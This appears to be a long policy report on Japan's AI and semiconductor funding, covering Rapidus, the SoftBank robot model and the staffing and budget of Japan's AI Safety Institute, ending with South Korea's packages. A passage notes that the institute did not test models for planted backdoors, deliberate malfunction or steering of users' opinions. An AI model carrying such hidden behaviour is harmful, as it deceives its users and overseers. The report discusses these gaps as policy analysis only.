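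An institute without legal powers needs developers to agree to give it access to their models. The American institute's director told CSIS that all the leading developers had committed to working with it on tests. But developers can choose whom they work with, and some told the Centre for Future Generations that they had picked the British institute because it did the best work. A small staff therefore limits how many tests an institute can run and also gives developers less reason to offer it their models.

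Legal power over AI developers might not have helped the three Asian institutes much. Nearly all the developers of the most advanced models were American, and a Korean or Singaporean order would have had force only over companies that wanted to do business in that country.

### Quick to open, with no budget line

Adding a safety institute to an existing host saves time and costs little at first, because the host already has offices, a payroll and some of the right specialists. Japan's institute opened less than eight weeks after Kishida announced it, and Singapore needed only a designation. South Korea took longer, mainly because it spent the summer studying other countries.

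An institute can open quickly and still be slow to produce results. The Centre for Future Generations thought that institutes built from scratch, such as the British one, were moving faster than those built on existing work. The EU had given the safety job to an office whose main task was to enforce a law, and more than 100 days after its launch that office still had no head for its AI safety unit. The think tank's counterexample was Singapore, which had built on an approach developed in 2019 but had already red-teamed a leading model by September 2024.

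The drawback is that an institute of this kind starts without its own budget line. Canada's federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for its institute, but METI's launch notice, NTU's notice and the press reports of the Korean opening contain no such figure. Japanese legislators voted on IPA's operating grant as a whole, and Singapore's institute was funded by a grant that predated it. The host can therefore move people or money to other work without anyone outside noticing. A separate budget line does not guarantee stability, since the American institute's $10 million depended on Congress every year, but it would make a cut public.

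What an institute does first can also depend on money set aside for other purposes. Kim said the Korean institute would test for deepfakes because the government had already budgeted for measures against them in 2025.

In its February 2025 report, Japan AISI called itself a "virtual organization" and described practical problems with this arrangement. Its members worked under different rules for handling information, and so many agencies were involved that it was hard to act quickly. Limits on civil servants' pay also made it difficult to recruit AI specialists. The institute repeated all of these complaints a year later in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026), when it still had about 30 staff.

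## Japan's ¥10 trillion framework and the money for Rapidus, November 2024 to 2026

On 22 November 2024, Japan's cabinet promised AI and chips more than ¥10 trillion (about $67 billion) in support over seven years, to fiscal 2030. Japan's AI safety institute had then been open for nine months and had no budget line of its own. The cabinet's framework is a plan, so parliament still votes on the money budget by budget. By April 2026, parliament had approved about ¥3.3 trillion.

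### What the ¥10 trillion consists of

About ¥6 trillion of the framework is for grants and commissioned work, according to the Cabinet Office and METI's *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), slides for a government working group. It mainly funds research and chip plants. Another ¥4 trillion or more is financial support (shares and loan guarantees) for mass-producing next-generation chips and for the computing centres that run AI.

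The final cost to taxpayers could therefore range from about ¥6 trillion plus interest, if the shares hold their value and no borrower defaults, to the full ¥10 trillion.

The framework is also less of a jump than its size suggests. Its ¥6 trillion for grants and research averages about ¥860 billion a year over seven years. Cabinet Office and METI slides list earlier AI and chip budgets of ¥774 billion for fiscal 2021, about ¥1.3 trillion for 2022 and about ¥1.1 trillion for 2023. The 2023 figure may be too low, because a table of chip funds in the same slides adds up to ¥1,747 billion for that year. The government was therefore already spending more on grants and research than the framework's average. The framework added shares, guarantees and a commitment several years ahead, which companies want before they decide on a plant.

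The government hopes this support will lead to more than ¥50 trillion of public and private investment in Japan over ten years, with roughly four private yen for each public one. The target doesn't separate investment that the support causes from investment that companies would have made anyway, which could be large because world demand for AI chips is rising fast. METI also has a target that is easier to check, which is for sales of chips made in Japan to reach ¥15 trillion in 2030. It counted ¥9.4 trillion in 2024, up from ¥7.4 trillion in 2020.

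### Bonds, dividends and decarbonisation money

Chip plants need a lot of money at once, so the government changed the law to let it issue bridging bonds, which cover the cost until other revenue comes in. METI's outline of the bill gives no amount for these bonds. Under the outline, the government will repay them from the investment account of its Fiscal Investment and Loan Programme. Through that account the state invests in companies and collects dividends on shares it owns.

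Repaying the chip bonds from dividends spares the government a new tax, but those dividends then can't pay for anything else. The same investment account may also fund chip and AI support directly, and the general budget may do so too, using money that METI's older funds return to the treasury.

Money also comes from the special account for energy measures, which includes the proceeds of decarbonisation bonds. The link to chips is that more efficient ones use less electricity. According to METI's budget request for fiscal 2026, decarbonisation money supplied ¥179.7 billion, or 54%, of the ministry's initial AI and chip budget for fiscal 2025. The government set up a new account for chips and AI inside the energy account, so the money is listed under energy.

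The revised law also gave new powers to IPA, the safety institute's host. Since August 2025, IPA has been able to buy shares in a chipmaker that METI selects through an open call, provide it with buildings and equipment, and guarantee its debts. IPA can also guarantee the debts of companies that install large servers and cooling systems for AI. METI selected Rapidus as the chipmaker on 21 November 2025.

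### Four budgets, and a fourfold rise that was mostly a move

In April 2026 METI set out the budgets that parliament had passed, or was about to pass, under the framework. The table groups them by purpose, in billions of yen.

| Purpose | FY2024 supplementary | FY2025 initial | FY2025 supplementary | FY2026 initial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Research on chips, communications and AI models | 991.6 | 161.7 | 153.7 | 673.8 |
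| Grants for chip plants | 471.4 | – | – | – |
| Shares in a next-generation chipmaker | – | 100.0 | – | 150.0 |
| AI model for robots | – | – | – | 387.3 |
| Shared facilities for chip design and manufacture | – | 31.8 | 98.8 | – |
| Other | – | 39.3 | – | 27.9 |
| **Total** | **1,463.0** | **332.8** | **252.5** | **1,239.0** |

The "other" money for fiscal 2026 includes about ¥21 billion that METI's slides do not itemise.

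The framework's totals by fiscal year are ¥1,463.0 billion for 2024, ¥585.3 billion for 2025 and ¥1,239.0 billion so far for 2026. The 2025 total is lower largely because much of the 2024 supplementary money paid for work in 2025.

METI's initial budget for AI and chips rose by ¥906.2 billion in fiscal 2026, to 3.7 times its previous size, but the supplementary budget shrank by ¥1,210.5 billion over the same period. The official grouping pairs each supplementary budget with the next initial one. On that basis, total funding fell 17%, from ¥1,795.8 billion to ¥1,491.5 billion.

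METI's slides don't state how much money it moved from supplementary to initial budgets, but the table allows an estimate. The research line fell by ¥837.9 billion in the supplementary budget and rose by ¥512.1 billion in the initial one. If that whole increase is moved money, it accounts for 57% of the rise. Most of the remainder is for the robot model, which has its own budget line for the first time. The estimate is rough because projects within the research line change from year to year, and the 2024 research money could already fund AI models for robots.

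The four budgets total ¥3,287.3 billion. Only ¥250 billion of this is for shares, so grants and commissioned work have used about half of their ¥6 trillion with four fiscal years left. Almost all of the ¥4 trillion for financial support is unspent, but guarantees need little money in advance, so appropriations are a poor guide to how much risk the state will have taken on by 2030.

The money has also become more concentrated. METI plans to give Rapidus ¥631.5 billion for research in fiscal 2026 and has bought ¥150 billion of its shares. If the research money comes wholly from that year's budget, as METI's schedule implies, the two sums make up 63% of the ¥1,239 billion. Another 31% goes to the robot model.

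### Research contracts for Rapidus

By the end of fiscal 2025, the state had committed about ¥1.7 trillion to commissioned research at Rapidus, including ¥330 billion from the company's first year. It added ¥631.5 billion for fiscal 2026 after outside experts reviewed the work and judged it on track. METI divides this into ¥514.1 billion for making chips on wafers and ¥117.4 billion for packaging, the later stage of joining finished chips together and enclosing them. The fiscal 2026 money brings the research total to about ¥2.35 trillion, and METI expects to add around ¥300 billion in fiscal 2027.

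The research agency NEDO owns buildings and equipment that it paid for under these contracts. In fiscal 2027 and 2028, the government intends to transfer them to Rapidus in return for shares. Part of the research spending would then become an investment, which may gain or lose value. Adding the value of those shares to the research total would count the same money twice.

The transfer would normally trigger a tax on acquiring property, and METI has asked for relief from it. The ministry also wants to extend an existing tax break on the capital that Rapidus receives from IPA. It estimates that this break reduces local revenue by ¥328 million a year, which is much smaller than the other sums but isn't included in any total of state support for the company.

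### Shares, votes and a veto

On 27 February 2026 the government bought its first ¥100 billion of Rapidus shares through IPA, and 32 companies invested ¥167.6 billion, as Jiji Press reported in *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds*. METI had expected about ¥130 billion from the companies. A second public investment, of ¥150 billion, followed on 5 June. According to Evertiq's *Rapidus Corporation completes $943 million funding round* (2026), this took the company's capital to ¥424.95 billion. The state has supplied 59% of that.

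After the February investment the state had provided over a third of Rapidus's capital, but the deal normally limited it to 11.5% of the votes. If the company's management deteriorated, the state's share of the votes could rise to 40%. Officials told Jiji Press that the further ¥150 billion would raise the figure to 60%. They presumably meant the emergency maximum, since METI's design keeps the state's normal vote as small as it can while leaving the state the largest shareholder. In an emergency, METI wants two thirds of the votes, or as close to that as possible.

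The state also holds a "golden share", which lets it veto important decisions regardless of how many votes it has. METI mainly wants this power for economic security, for example to block a deal that would let Rapidus's technology leak abroad.

Keeping officials out of daily business is reasonable, because customers and private investors may not trust a chipmaker that a ministry runs. But under this arrangement the public provides most of the capital and has little say until something goes wrong. METI will have to notice trouble early, and it has promised regular monitoring with outside experts. Some of the ¥980 million for surveys in its fiscal 2026 budget pays for advisers on how to use the state's shareholder rights.

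In October 2026 METI revealed a plan to invest ¥400 billion more in Rapidus, which would bring the state's total to ¥650 billion. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026), a Jiji Press report, breaks the new money down into ¥150 billion for fiscal 2027, ¥150 billion for 2028 and ¥100 billion for 2029. *〈政府出資は4000億円へ〉国の強力支援を正当化する｢究極の顧客｣､ラピダスが挑む2ナノ半導体量産化という高い山* (横山, 2026), published the month before, has a different ¥400 billion in its headline, which matches the ¥250 billion already invested plus the ¥150 billion for fiscal 2027.

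### What Rapidus still needs

In March 2026 METI estimated that bringing 2-nanometre chips into production would cost more than ¥4 trillion, and the next generation, at 1.4 nanometres, at least ¥3 trillion. Rapidus aims to start mass-producing the 2-nanometre chips in the second half of fiscal 2027 and to list on the stock market around fiscal 2031.

| Source of money | Committed by June 2026 | Planned |
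|---|---:|---|
| State research contracts | about ¥2,350bn | about ¥300bn more in fiscal 2027 |
| State shares | ¥250bn | ¥400bn more by fiscal 2029 |
| Private shares | ¥175bn | about ¥1 trillion in all |
| Bank loans, with some state guarantees | – | more than ¥2 trillion from fiscal 2027 |

If every plan in the table works out, the company will have about ¥6.3 trillion, some ¥700 billion short of METI's minimum estimate. Sales are supposed to cover part of the cost, and METI has left open how much more public research money it will provide after fiscal 2027.

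The state has committed about ¥2.6 trillion so far. TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026) gives the same total, citing the broadcaster NHK. Private shareholders have supplied about 6% of the combined public and private money. Planned research contracts and share purchases would bring the public total to about ¥3.3 trillion, not counting any losses on guarantees.

The new state shares are partly meant to attract bank loans. Banks want a company to have enough capital before they lend, and Rapidus hopes to borrow about ¥2 trillion, as 권 (2026) reported in *日정부, 라피더스에 2029년까지 2.1조원 추가 출자 검토*, citing the Yomiuri newspaper. The state would also guarantee some of the debt. Loans on those terms would be weak evidence that the banks believe in Rapidus, because taxpayers would stand to lose money before the banks did. The companies that bought shares took a real risk, but they have put in only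 about a sixth of the private capital that METI hopes for.

横山 saw both raising funds and finding customers as major difficulties, and thought that Rapidus had yet to win the private sector's full confidence. The two problems are connected because lenders will want to see orders, and customers will want to know that the factory will still be running in several years.

METI is also spending public money to create customers for Rapidus. It has set aside ¥130.6 billion for a design centre at AIST, a state research institute. The centre should open in the second half of fiscal 2026. METI estimates that designing a single cutting-edge chip can cost tens of billions of yen. Many firms that build robots or software have never designed one, so the centre will lend them design tools and offer tested circuit designs for Rapidus's 2-nanometre process. The government is also planning a research site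 in Chitose, where Rapidus has its plant, so that from fiscal 2029 chipmakers and their suppliers can share a new generation of machines for printing circuits. Neither project is part of the ¥2.6 trillion.

METI's funding plan doesn't include Rapidus's yield, the share of chips on each wafer that work. A wafer costs about the same to process whether half its chips work or nearly all of them, so a factory with a low yield has to charge more for each working chip or sell at a loss. Without the yield figure, outsiders can't tell from Rapidus's technical milestones whether it will be able to compete with TSMC on price.

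Politics make it hard for the government to stop funding Rapidus. In February, industry minister Ryosei Akazawa called the company a national project that "must succeed". He repeated the point in June, when Argus' *Japan adds funding for Rapidus semiconductor project* (2026) reported on the second share purchase. METI says further support depends on strict monitoring and on how much private money comes in, but Akazawa's statements make the threat to withhold support less believable.

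### Up to ¥1 trillion for a SoftBank-led AI model

The other big recipient is a group led by SoftBank, the telecoms and investment company that also helped found Rapidus. The government will pay the group up to ¥1 trillion over five years to build a Japanese foundation model, starting with the ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026, according to *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026). Later payments depend on progress.

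The government argues that Japan has fallen far behind in AI. The Cabinet Office and METI cite an estimate that private AI investment in 2024 was $0.93 billion in Japan and $109.08 billion in the United States. They think Japan's best chance is "physical AI", which controls robots, vehicles and factories, because Japanese manufacturers have data from their own production lines that nobody can collect from the web. The developers are supposed to start by matching the open models that Japanese companies commonly use today. They will then extend the model to more complex reasoning and more kinds of data, such as video and readings of wear and heat. Matching existing models is a modest goal for the money, and the project's value will depend mostly on the later steps.

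GENIAC, METI's older programme for AI developers, requires companies to share the cost. Since February 2024 it has paid half the price of computing power for large companies and two thirds for smaller ones, for six months at a time. One participant built a model with 100 billion parameters that, according to METI, beat OpenAI's GPT-4o in Japanese. The OECD policy database entry *AI and Semiconductor Industry Strengthening Framework* (2026) also lists ¥72.5 billion in grants for AI supercomputers at five companies, including Sakura Internet and KDDI. The robot model, by contrast, is commissioned work, and METI's description of the project includes no requirement for a matching contribution.

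That description contains no safety-testing condition either. METI writes that it will set the model's performance targets by established international measures and review them every year, but doesn't mention Japan AISI or any safety test before release. NEDO could still have added such a condition in its call for proposals or its contract with the group.

The yearly funding decision would be a convenient point for a safety test, because the government could hold back money until the developers had fixed a problem. A test would also suit the product, because a model that moves a robot arm or steers a vehicle can injure someone, whereas a chatbot's mistake is often only a wrong answer. The government is paying for work on safety rules for physical AI, but under a separate heading in the fiscal 2025 supplementary budget.

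Under those headings, Japan's initial budget for fiscal 2026 provides ¥455.9 billion across all ministries for developing AI and ¥1.1 billion for governance, which covers work to make AI trustworthy. The preceding supplementary budget provided ¥360.5 billion for development and ¥24.0 billion for governance. Parliament therefore approved nearly all the governance money through a supplementary budget, the kind of budget that Prime Minister Takaichi wants to stop relying on.

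### The 2027 requests and the growth strategy

METI submitted its request for fiscal 2027 on 31 August 2026. The Star's *Ministry seeks unprecedented US$49bil budget* (2026) puts it at ¥7.8 trillion, slightly above the figure Jiji Press reported eleven days earlier. According to Jiji Press, ¥4.525 trillion of the request falls under a new quota for investment in a "strong and prosperous" Japan, which has no preset ceiling. Ministries usually ask for more than they get, and without a ceiling they have even less reason to hold back, so the request is not yet evidence of what Japan will spend.

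METI wants funding for the first ¥150 billion of its new share purchases in Rapidus, and Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026) reported that the ministry was also considering the ¥300 billion for research. The ministry asked for the share money through the Fiscal Investment and Loan Programme, according to Newsweek Japan's *経産省、ラピダスに財投からの追加出資と税制優遇措置を要求* (2026), so it may fall outside the ministry's own budget total. The ¥150 billion for fiscal 2026 is included in the ¥1,239 billion, so a comparison of the two years would then have to add the new share money to the ministry's total.

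The cabinet's growth strategy, *日本成長戦略* (2026), dated 21 July, expects more than ¥370 trillion of public and private investment in 17 fields by fiscal 2040. AI and chips account for ¥101.6 trillion of this, according to *Japan puts JPY101.6 trillion AI chip push at heart of JPY370 trillion* (Yu, 2026). That is about twice the framework's ¥50 trillion, but over a longer period. Like the older figure, it is a hope about what companies will do, not a budget. The cabinet also wants sales of chips made in Japan to reach ¥40 trillion in 2040, and Japanese firms to win over 30% of the world market for AI robots by then.

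The cabinet intends to judge the 17 fields together over the medium and long term, rather than by whether individual projects succeed quickly. This is sensible for a portfolio of risky investments, some of which are bound to fail, but it also means that a project as large as Rapidus could miss its targets for years without counting as a failure.

The cabinet mentions safety testing once in the strategy's section on AI and chips, among the measures for AI systems specialised in particular industries. It says it will strengthen Japan AISI and the country's response to AI risks such as false information, but gives no sum or date.

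## Japan's AI Safety Institute: from 31 staff to a target of 200, 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 Japan AISI had 31 staff, and the prime minister wanted it to have 200. Parliament had approved ¥8.8 billion (about $59 million) to strengthen it, 23 times what it got from the previous year's supplementary budget. But the funding is one-time, and some of it does not go to the institute.

### The comparison with Britain and the United States

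On 7 April Japan's Cabinet Office presented its draft plan for the institute to the officials who coordinate AI policy across the ministries. It wrote that the institute had far less money and far fewer people than its British and American counterparts, and it set the three side by side:

| | Japan AISI | UK AISI | American centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 31, including people with other posts | about 200 or more, 90 of them specialists | about 30 |
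| Date of staff figure | 2026 | September 2025 | 2024 |
| Staff target | see below | 300 | 80 |
| Money | ¥380 million from the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget | £100 million at the start (about ¥20 billion) | $10 million for 2024 (about ¥1.5 billion) |
| Access to companies' models | none listed | privileged access to leading models | agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others on tests before release |

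The three sums cover different things. Japan's ¥380 million (about $2.5 million) comes from a single supplementary budget and leaves out whatever IPA paid from its operating grant. The British £100 million was meant to last until 2030, while the American $10 million was for one year. If the British money were spread evenly over seven years, it would come to about ¥2.9 billion a year, between seven and eight times Japan's ¥380 million. The full British sum shown in the table is more than 50 times the Japanese one.

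The staff figures don't fully support the Cabinet Office's claim either. The Cabinet Office put the American body's staff at 30, about the same as the Japanese body's. However, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), the Japanese edition of the institute's annual report, puts the American staff at about 60. The institute published that figure a week before the Cabinet Office used 30.

Neither the Cabinet Office nor the institute cites an American source for its US figure, or a British source for the British staff figure of about 200. The British AI Security Institute describes itself as part of the science and technology ministry, which matches the Cabinet Office's table but doesn't confirm its size or budget. The foreign columns are therefore second-hand and show what Japanese officials believed about the other two bodies. Even a sizeable error would not close the gap with Britain, but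 the gap with the United States could be anywhere from zero to a factor of two.

The last row of the table matters more for the institute's work than the headcounts. The British and American bodies could examine new models from leading developers, and the British one also had priority access to computing power. Most of the achievements the Cabinet Office listed for Japan were documents.

### What the institute could not do

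The Cabinet Office judged that the institute lacked the researchers, money and equipment to build its own testing tools or evaluate AI systems itself, and had therefore produced only safety guides for companies. It noted that other countries' institutes had their own computers and test facilities and examined the most advanced models before release.

Japan's state research institutes had expertise in AI safety, but the AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) could not direct them and only used their results. For example, the National Institute of Informatics built datasets for checking what language models write in Japanese, and Japan AISI passed them on to other countries under its own name. Contractors such as NEC wrote Japan AISI's testing software.

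National security was another gap. The institute did not check models for backdoors, hidden functions that someone can trigger later. It also did not test whether a developer had deliberately built a model to malfunction or to steer its users' opinions.

The Cabinet Office had a reason to be harsh, because it was arguing for more money and a larger role for itself, but AISI Japan's own annual report gives a similar account. The report describes the institute as a small group of experts and lists the ability to carry out its own evaluations among its future plans.

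### December 2025: the money came before the target

The government had decided to enlarge the institute before the prime minister mentioned a staff of 200. On 12 December 2025, Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* reported that the institute's staff of roughly 30 would "immediately" double under a draft of the country's first AI Basic Plan. Parliament passed the supplementary budget containing the ¥8.8 billion four days later.

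On 19 December the governing Liberal Democratic Party's digital policy group, which had called for a safety institute two years earlier, published emergency proposals for strengthening the institute. The party wanted developers around the world to ask the institute to test their most advanced models before release. Other state agencies and private companies would help with the tests at first, and the institute would later do them itself. The party also wanted the institute to become better at evaluating AI-enabled cyberattacks and AI-enabled defences.

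To get there, the party asked the government to:

- use the supplementary budget to reach 60 people quickly, with the British institute as the benchmark
- have every ministry lend staff, and have those most involved in digital policy lend several people each
- let the institute pay AI specialists more than civil servants earn
- give it stable operating grants from both METI and the Cabinet Office, which would share responsibility for it
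- consider hosting an international AI summit in Japan soon

Prime Minister Takaichi went much further on the same day, telling the government's AI Strategy Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet, to aim for an institute of about 200 people, "on a par with the UK". Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the industry minister, were to bring in people from every ministry and from companies and universities. According to the Cabinet Office's *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, Takaichi also said the government's latest economic package included more than ¥400 billion of AI measures. The institute's ¥8.8 billion would be about 2% of that.

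Japan's cabinet approved the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) on 23 December, committing the government to expand the institute's staff immediately to about twice its current level, or about 60 people, as the party had requested. The plan mentions the British institute's staff of 200 only as a benchmark, not as a formal target.

In October 2025 the institute signed a memorandum with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as an early step towards winning developers' cooperation. According to the Cabinet Office, the two would share information about evaluations, develop testing tools and benchmarks, and exchange views on where AI was heading. These points do not give the institute a right to test a model before its release. The Cabinet Office wants the institute to begin by checking whether new products from companies with such memoranda could be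 misused, so the institute will need Anthropic to agree to more than the memorandum's main points.

### What the ¥8.8 billion pays for

The Cabinet Office described four uses for the money at a meeting in March 2026, and repeated them in its April plan. It gave a total but no sum for any of the four. METI had written two detailed spending plans in January, which cover most of the same work and have targets but no yen figures either. The fullest breakdown possible is therefore by recipient and result:

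| Use | Who receives the money | What they must deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Guide and testing tool for AI agents | IPA, then companies | one guide and one tool |
| Benchmarks for AI safety | IPA, then companies | three datasets, one testing program and a certification scheme |
| Industry working groups and guidelines | IPA | one publication by September 2026, updated business guidelines by March 2027 and one event with foreign institutes |
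| Safety of robots and other physical AI | AIST, with universities and companies | trials on four products or services, reports to the institute, and guidance for companies by March 2027 |
| Survey on testing advanced models before release | not stated | not stated |

Japan's Cabinet Office has published METI's plan for the first two lines, so the money is easy to trace from the treasury to the contractor. It came from the Cabinet Office's budget, under a programme that helps research reach practical use. On 30 January 2026 the Cabinet Office transferred the institute's supplementary money to METI. METI passes it to IPA as an operating grant, and IPA, acting for the institute, commissions companies to do much of the work.

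One group of contractors studies how to secure systems of several AI agents working together. Agents plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, so a mistake by one can cause mistakes by others. The contractors then write software to test these systems, both for general use and for fields such as healthcare and robotics.

A second group of contractors develops benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a method for scoring the answers. They prepare separate sets for training and testing, so that developers can improve a model without seeing the test questions. The plan covers risks including bias, false information, leaks of private data and attempts to make a model break its safety rules. The contractors also study certification schemes in Japan and abroad, and METI wants to have a scheme for certifying AI systems by the end of the project.

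METI's schedule for both groups ends in March 2027. Its targets count products without setting a standard for their quality, so a testing tool would meet the target even if nobody used it. There is no target for how many of the most advanced models the institute should test.

Contracting out is probably the quickest way for a staff of 31 to get a benchmark, but it does less to meet the party's aim that the institute eventually run tests itself. Engineers learn a lot from building a test and seeing it fail, and many of those engineers will work for the contractors. The institute needs enough experts of its own to write the specifications and to recognize poor work from contractors.

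The robot-safety part of the ¥8.8 billion does not pass through the institute, which only receives AIST's reports on the work. The Cabinet Office's April plan describes this work as commissioned from AIST, but under METI's plan for the project, the ministry funds AIST directly through an operating grant. AIST can then commission universities and companies or do joint research with them. Dividing the full ¥8.8 billion by the institute's staff would therefore overstate its budget per person.

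AIST must develop safety tests for robots that work alongside people and for AI that helps people in daily life, and try them out on two products or services of each kind. METI intends the institute's working groups to use the results. AIST must also publish a guideline with standards for AI agents. The institute's contractors are preparing a guide to agents too, so the two documents will need close coordination to avoid giving companies conflicting advice.

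The survey in the last row of the table is the work closest to what the British institute does. The Cabinet Office described it as a step towards a dedicated test facility for the most advanced models, agents and physical AI. Neither of METI's plans lists the survey among its tasks, so its budget and contractor are unclear.

METI justifies the first plan as a way to increase private investment in AI, on the theory that good guides and tests would reassure companies that hold back because they worry about the risks. The evidence for this is mixed. In a government survey that the Cabinet Office cited in March, 40.4% of people who did not use generative AI said they had no need for it, and 38.6% did not know how to use it. Safety tests will not change much for either group. The argument is stronger for companies, since the Cabinet Office found that Japanese firms were more anxious about the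 risks of generative AI than American or German firms.

### Sixty, one hundred and two hundred people

The April plan includes a roadmap with two staffing goals, neither of which is the prime minister's 200:

| Goal | Deadline | Who set it | Increase from 31 |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 60 people | within a year (fiscal 2026) | the governing party, then the Cabinet Office's roadmap | 29 |
| 100 people | within three years (fiscal 2028) | the Cabinet Office's roadmap | 69 |
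| 200 people | none | Takaichi's instruction | 169 |

Fiscal 2028 ends in March 2029. If the institute met both of its dated goals, it would add 20 people a year between the two dates. At that pace, it would not reach 200 until 2034. By the Japanese count, the British institute already had about 200 people in September 2025 and was aiming for 300.

The Cabinet Office expected nearly half of the first increase to come from the 13 officials on loan from the ministries, who were to start between April and July 2026. It had planned their jobs:

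- five to work on safety guidelines for fields such as healthcare, robotics, finance and education, as well as data quality and certification
- three to run the organisation, including its accounts, contracts and hiring
- three to work on AI security and national security
- one to deal with foreign institutes
- one to study how people use and misuse AI

If all 13 borrowed officials arrived and nobody left, the institute would have 44 people and need to recruit another 16. It had begun hiring engineers, mainly researchers. The borrowed officials would be junior managers, and the Cabinet Office did not ask for technical specialists. They could take over paperwork that now keeps experts from their research, but they would do little for the institute's ability to test models. They would also leave after a year or two, soon after learning the job.

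The staff had barely grown until then. It numbered about 30 in both January 2025 and March 2026, even though the cabinet had promised in December 2025 to double it immediately. The secretariat had six teams in March, but its slides from July 2026 show three groups, for planning, evaluation research and safety verification. Judging by their names, two of the three work on testing. The slides don't give a headcount, so the latest available figure is 31, from April, and it is unclear whether the 13 officials arrived.

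The institute's duties are growing too. The Cabinet Office wants it to develop benchmarks for individual industries, build its own test environment, collect reports of AI accidents and attacks, and help the government investigate harmful uses of AI under the AI law of 2025. The roadmap includes tests of whether AI can help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Officials also marked on it the spread of AI agents in products and then the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things a person can. During consultations in March, the Cabinet Office heard that the institute should set priorities to match its resources and timetable, which is sound advice because even 60 people could not do all of this well.

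### Why one-off money makes permanent posts hard to fund

The institute's funding has come mainly from supplementary budgets, as far as the public figures show:

| Budget | Sum | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| Fiscal 2024 supplementary | ¥380 million | Japan AISI |
| Fiscal 2025 initial | ¥600 million | AI safety across the whole government |
| Fiscal 2025 supplementary | ¥8,800 million | strengthening Japan AISI, including AIST's work |
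| Fiscal 2026 initial | ¥1,100 million | AI governance across the whole government, with no line named for Japan AISI |

The ¥600 million figure comes from the Cabinet Office's summary of the fiscal 2025 AI budget, which names the institute as the central body for AI safety but lists no separate amount for it.

The government considered giving the institute a line in the regular budget. In its request for fiscal 2026, the Cabinet Office included a new item, apparently worth ¥680 million, for the institute and its partners to help users keep AI agents secure. The initial budget has no such item. The government-wide summary names two main projects within the ¥1.1 billion for governance: about ¥800 million for the science ministry's research on making AI models transparent and reliable, and about ¥100 million for investigations under the AI law. The supplementary budget did include work on agent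 security, and METI wrote that it was bringing forward its plans to strengthen the institute. It seems the institute gave up a modest line in the regular budget, which it might have kept in later years, for a much larger one-time sum.

Supplementary money suits one-off purchases such as datasets or computers better than permanent staff, who need a salary every year. If each member of staff costs ¥15 million a year, including an office and equipment, the institute would need ¥0.9 billion a year for 60 people, ¥1.5 billion for 100 and ¥3 billion for 200. Someone hired at 35 would cost ¥450 million by the age of 65. ¥8.8 billion could cover 60 people for almost ten years, but the government has assigned the money to research, tools and guides, most of them due by March 2027.

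An agency in this position can offer short contracts, borrow officials or buy services from companies. It is hard to recruit AI specialists on short contracts because they can find better-paid and more secure work elsewhere. According to the Cabinet Office, METI and IPA were revising the pay rules in early 2026 so that the institute could offer higher and more flexible salaries. Higher salaries would help with recruitment but make the staff harder to fund, since the institute's budget is not guaranteed to be renewed.

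The institute's hiring record fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The new money reached METI only at the end of January 2026, and two months is a short time to recruit researchers. Specialists are also scarce everywhere.

The Cabinet Office listed securing a stable source of funds as a medium- to long-term task, and in April it still described the matter as needing study. At the cost assumed above, a staff of 200 would cost nearly three times what the government's initial budget for fiscal 2026 provides for all AI governance.

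### The second AI Basic Plan and the fiscal 2027 budget

The cabinet approved a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, as MLex's *Japan adopts second AI Basic Plan, targets agentic AI and sovereignty* (2026) reported. The first had been in force for less than seven months. Jiji Press's *Japan Revises AI Policy Guidelines to Bolster Cybersecurity* (2026) linked the early revision to rapid technical progress, including the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and to the growing threat of cyberattacks using advanced AI.

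The institute got more security work as a result. In the draft sent to the cabinet's AI headquarters, the government assigns it to gather information on how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence, and to evaluate them. The work is part of a wider security package, Project YATA-Shield, under which ministries will also use advanced AI to look for weaknesses in important government systems. The institute is to evaluate powerful models actively to prevent threats to national security. Three months earlier, the Cabinet Office had written that it did no security analysis of that kind.

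Under the draft, ministries are to set up a way for the institute's evaluations to inform regulations, guidelines and their own use of AI. This is a useful change, because without it a bad test result might lead only to a report.

However, the draft is vaguer about staffing than the first plan. The government again promises to strengthen the institute fundamentally and recruit people with technical expertise, but the governance section no longer includes the promise to double the staff or the comparison with Britain's 200. This omission makes the earlier goals harder to enforce, though it doesn't cancel them. Yet the same draft breaks down the ¥101.6 trillion of investment expected in AI and chips by fiscal 2040 into ¥68.0 trillion for chips, ¥23.1 trillion for AI specialised in particular industries and ¥10.5 trillion for physical AI.

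It is unclear how much money, if any, the ministries have requested for the institute in fiscal 2027. METI's request for AI and chips doesn't show this, because the institute's share could be in IPA's operating grant or the Cabinet Office's own budget. The cabinet usually approves the next year's draft budget in late December. The fiscal 2027 budget matters more than usual for the institute, because METI's projects for it end in March 2027 and Takaichi wants to stop relying on the supplementary budgets that have paid for most of the institute's growth.

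## South Korea's semiconductor and computing packages, 2024 to 2026

South Korea announced larger sums than Japan in these years, but intended to recover most of the money. Its biggest package, the National Growth Fund, was initially set at ₩150 trillion (about $107 billion) over five years, with ₩1 trillion from the treasury in the first year. The 2026 AI budget was only ₩9.9 trillion ($7.1 billion), but it may well cost taxpayers more than the fund, which mostly lends and invests its money.

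| Package | Announced | Headline | Period | Lent, invested or private | Spent for good |
|---|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Chip support package | May 2024 | ₩26tn | mostly to 2027 | ₩18.1tn | over ₩5tn for research and training, plus some infrastructure |
| Enlarged chip package | April 2025 | ₩33tn, including the ₩26tn | treasury part to 2026 | at least ₩20tn | over ₩4tn by 2026 |
| National Growth Fund | September 2025 | ₩150tn, later ₩200tn | five years | all of it | nothing planned, but the treasury takes the first losses |
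| AI budget | December 2025 | ₩9.9tn | 2026 | no split | at most ₩9.9tn |
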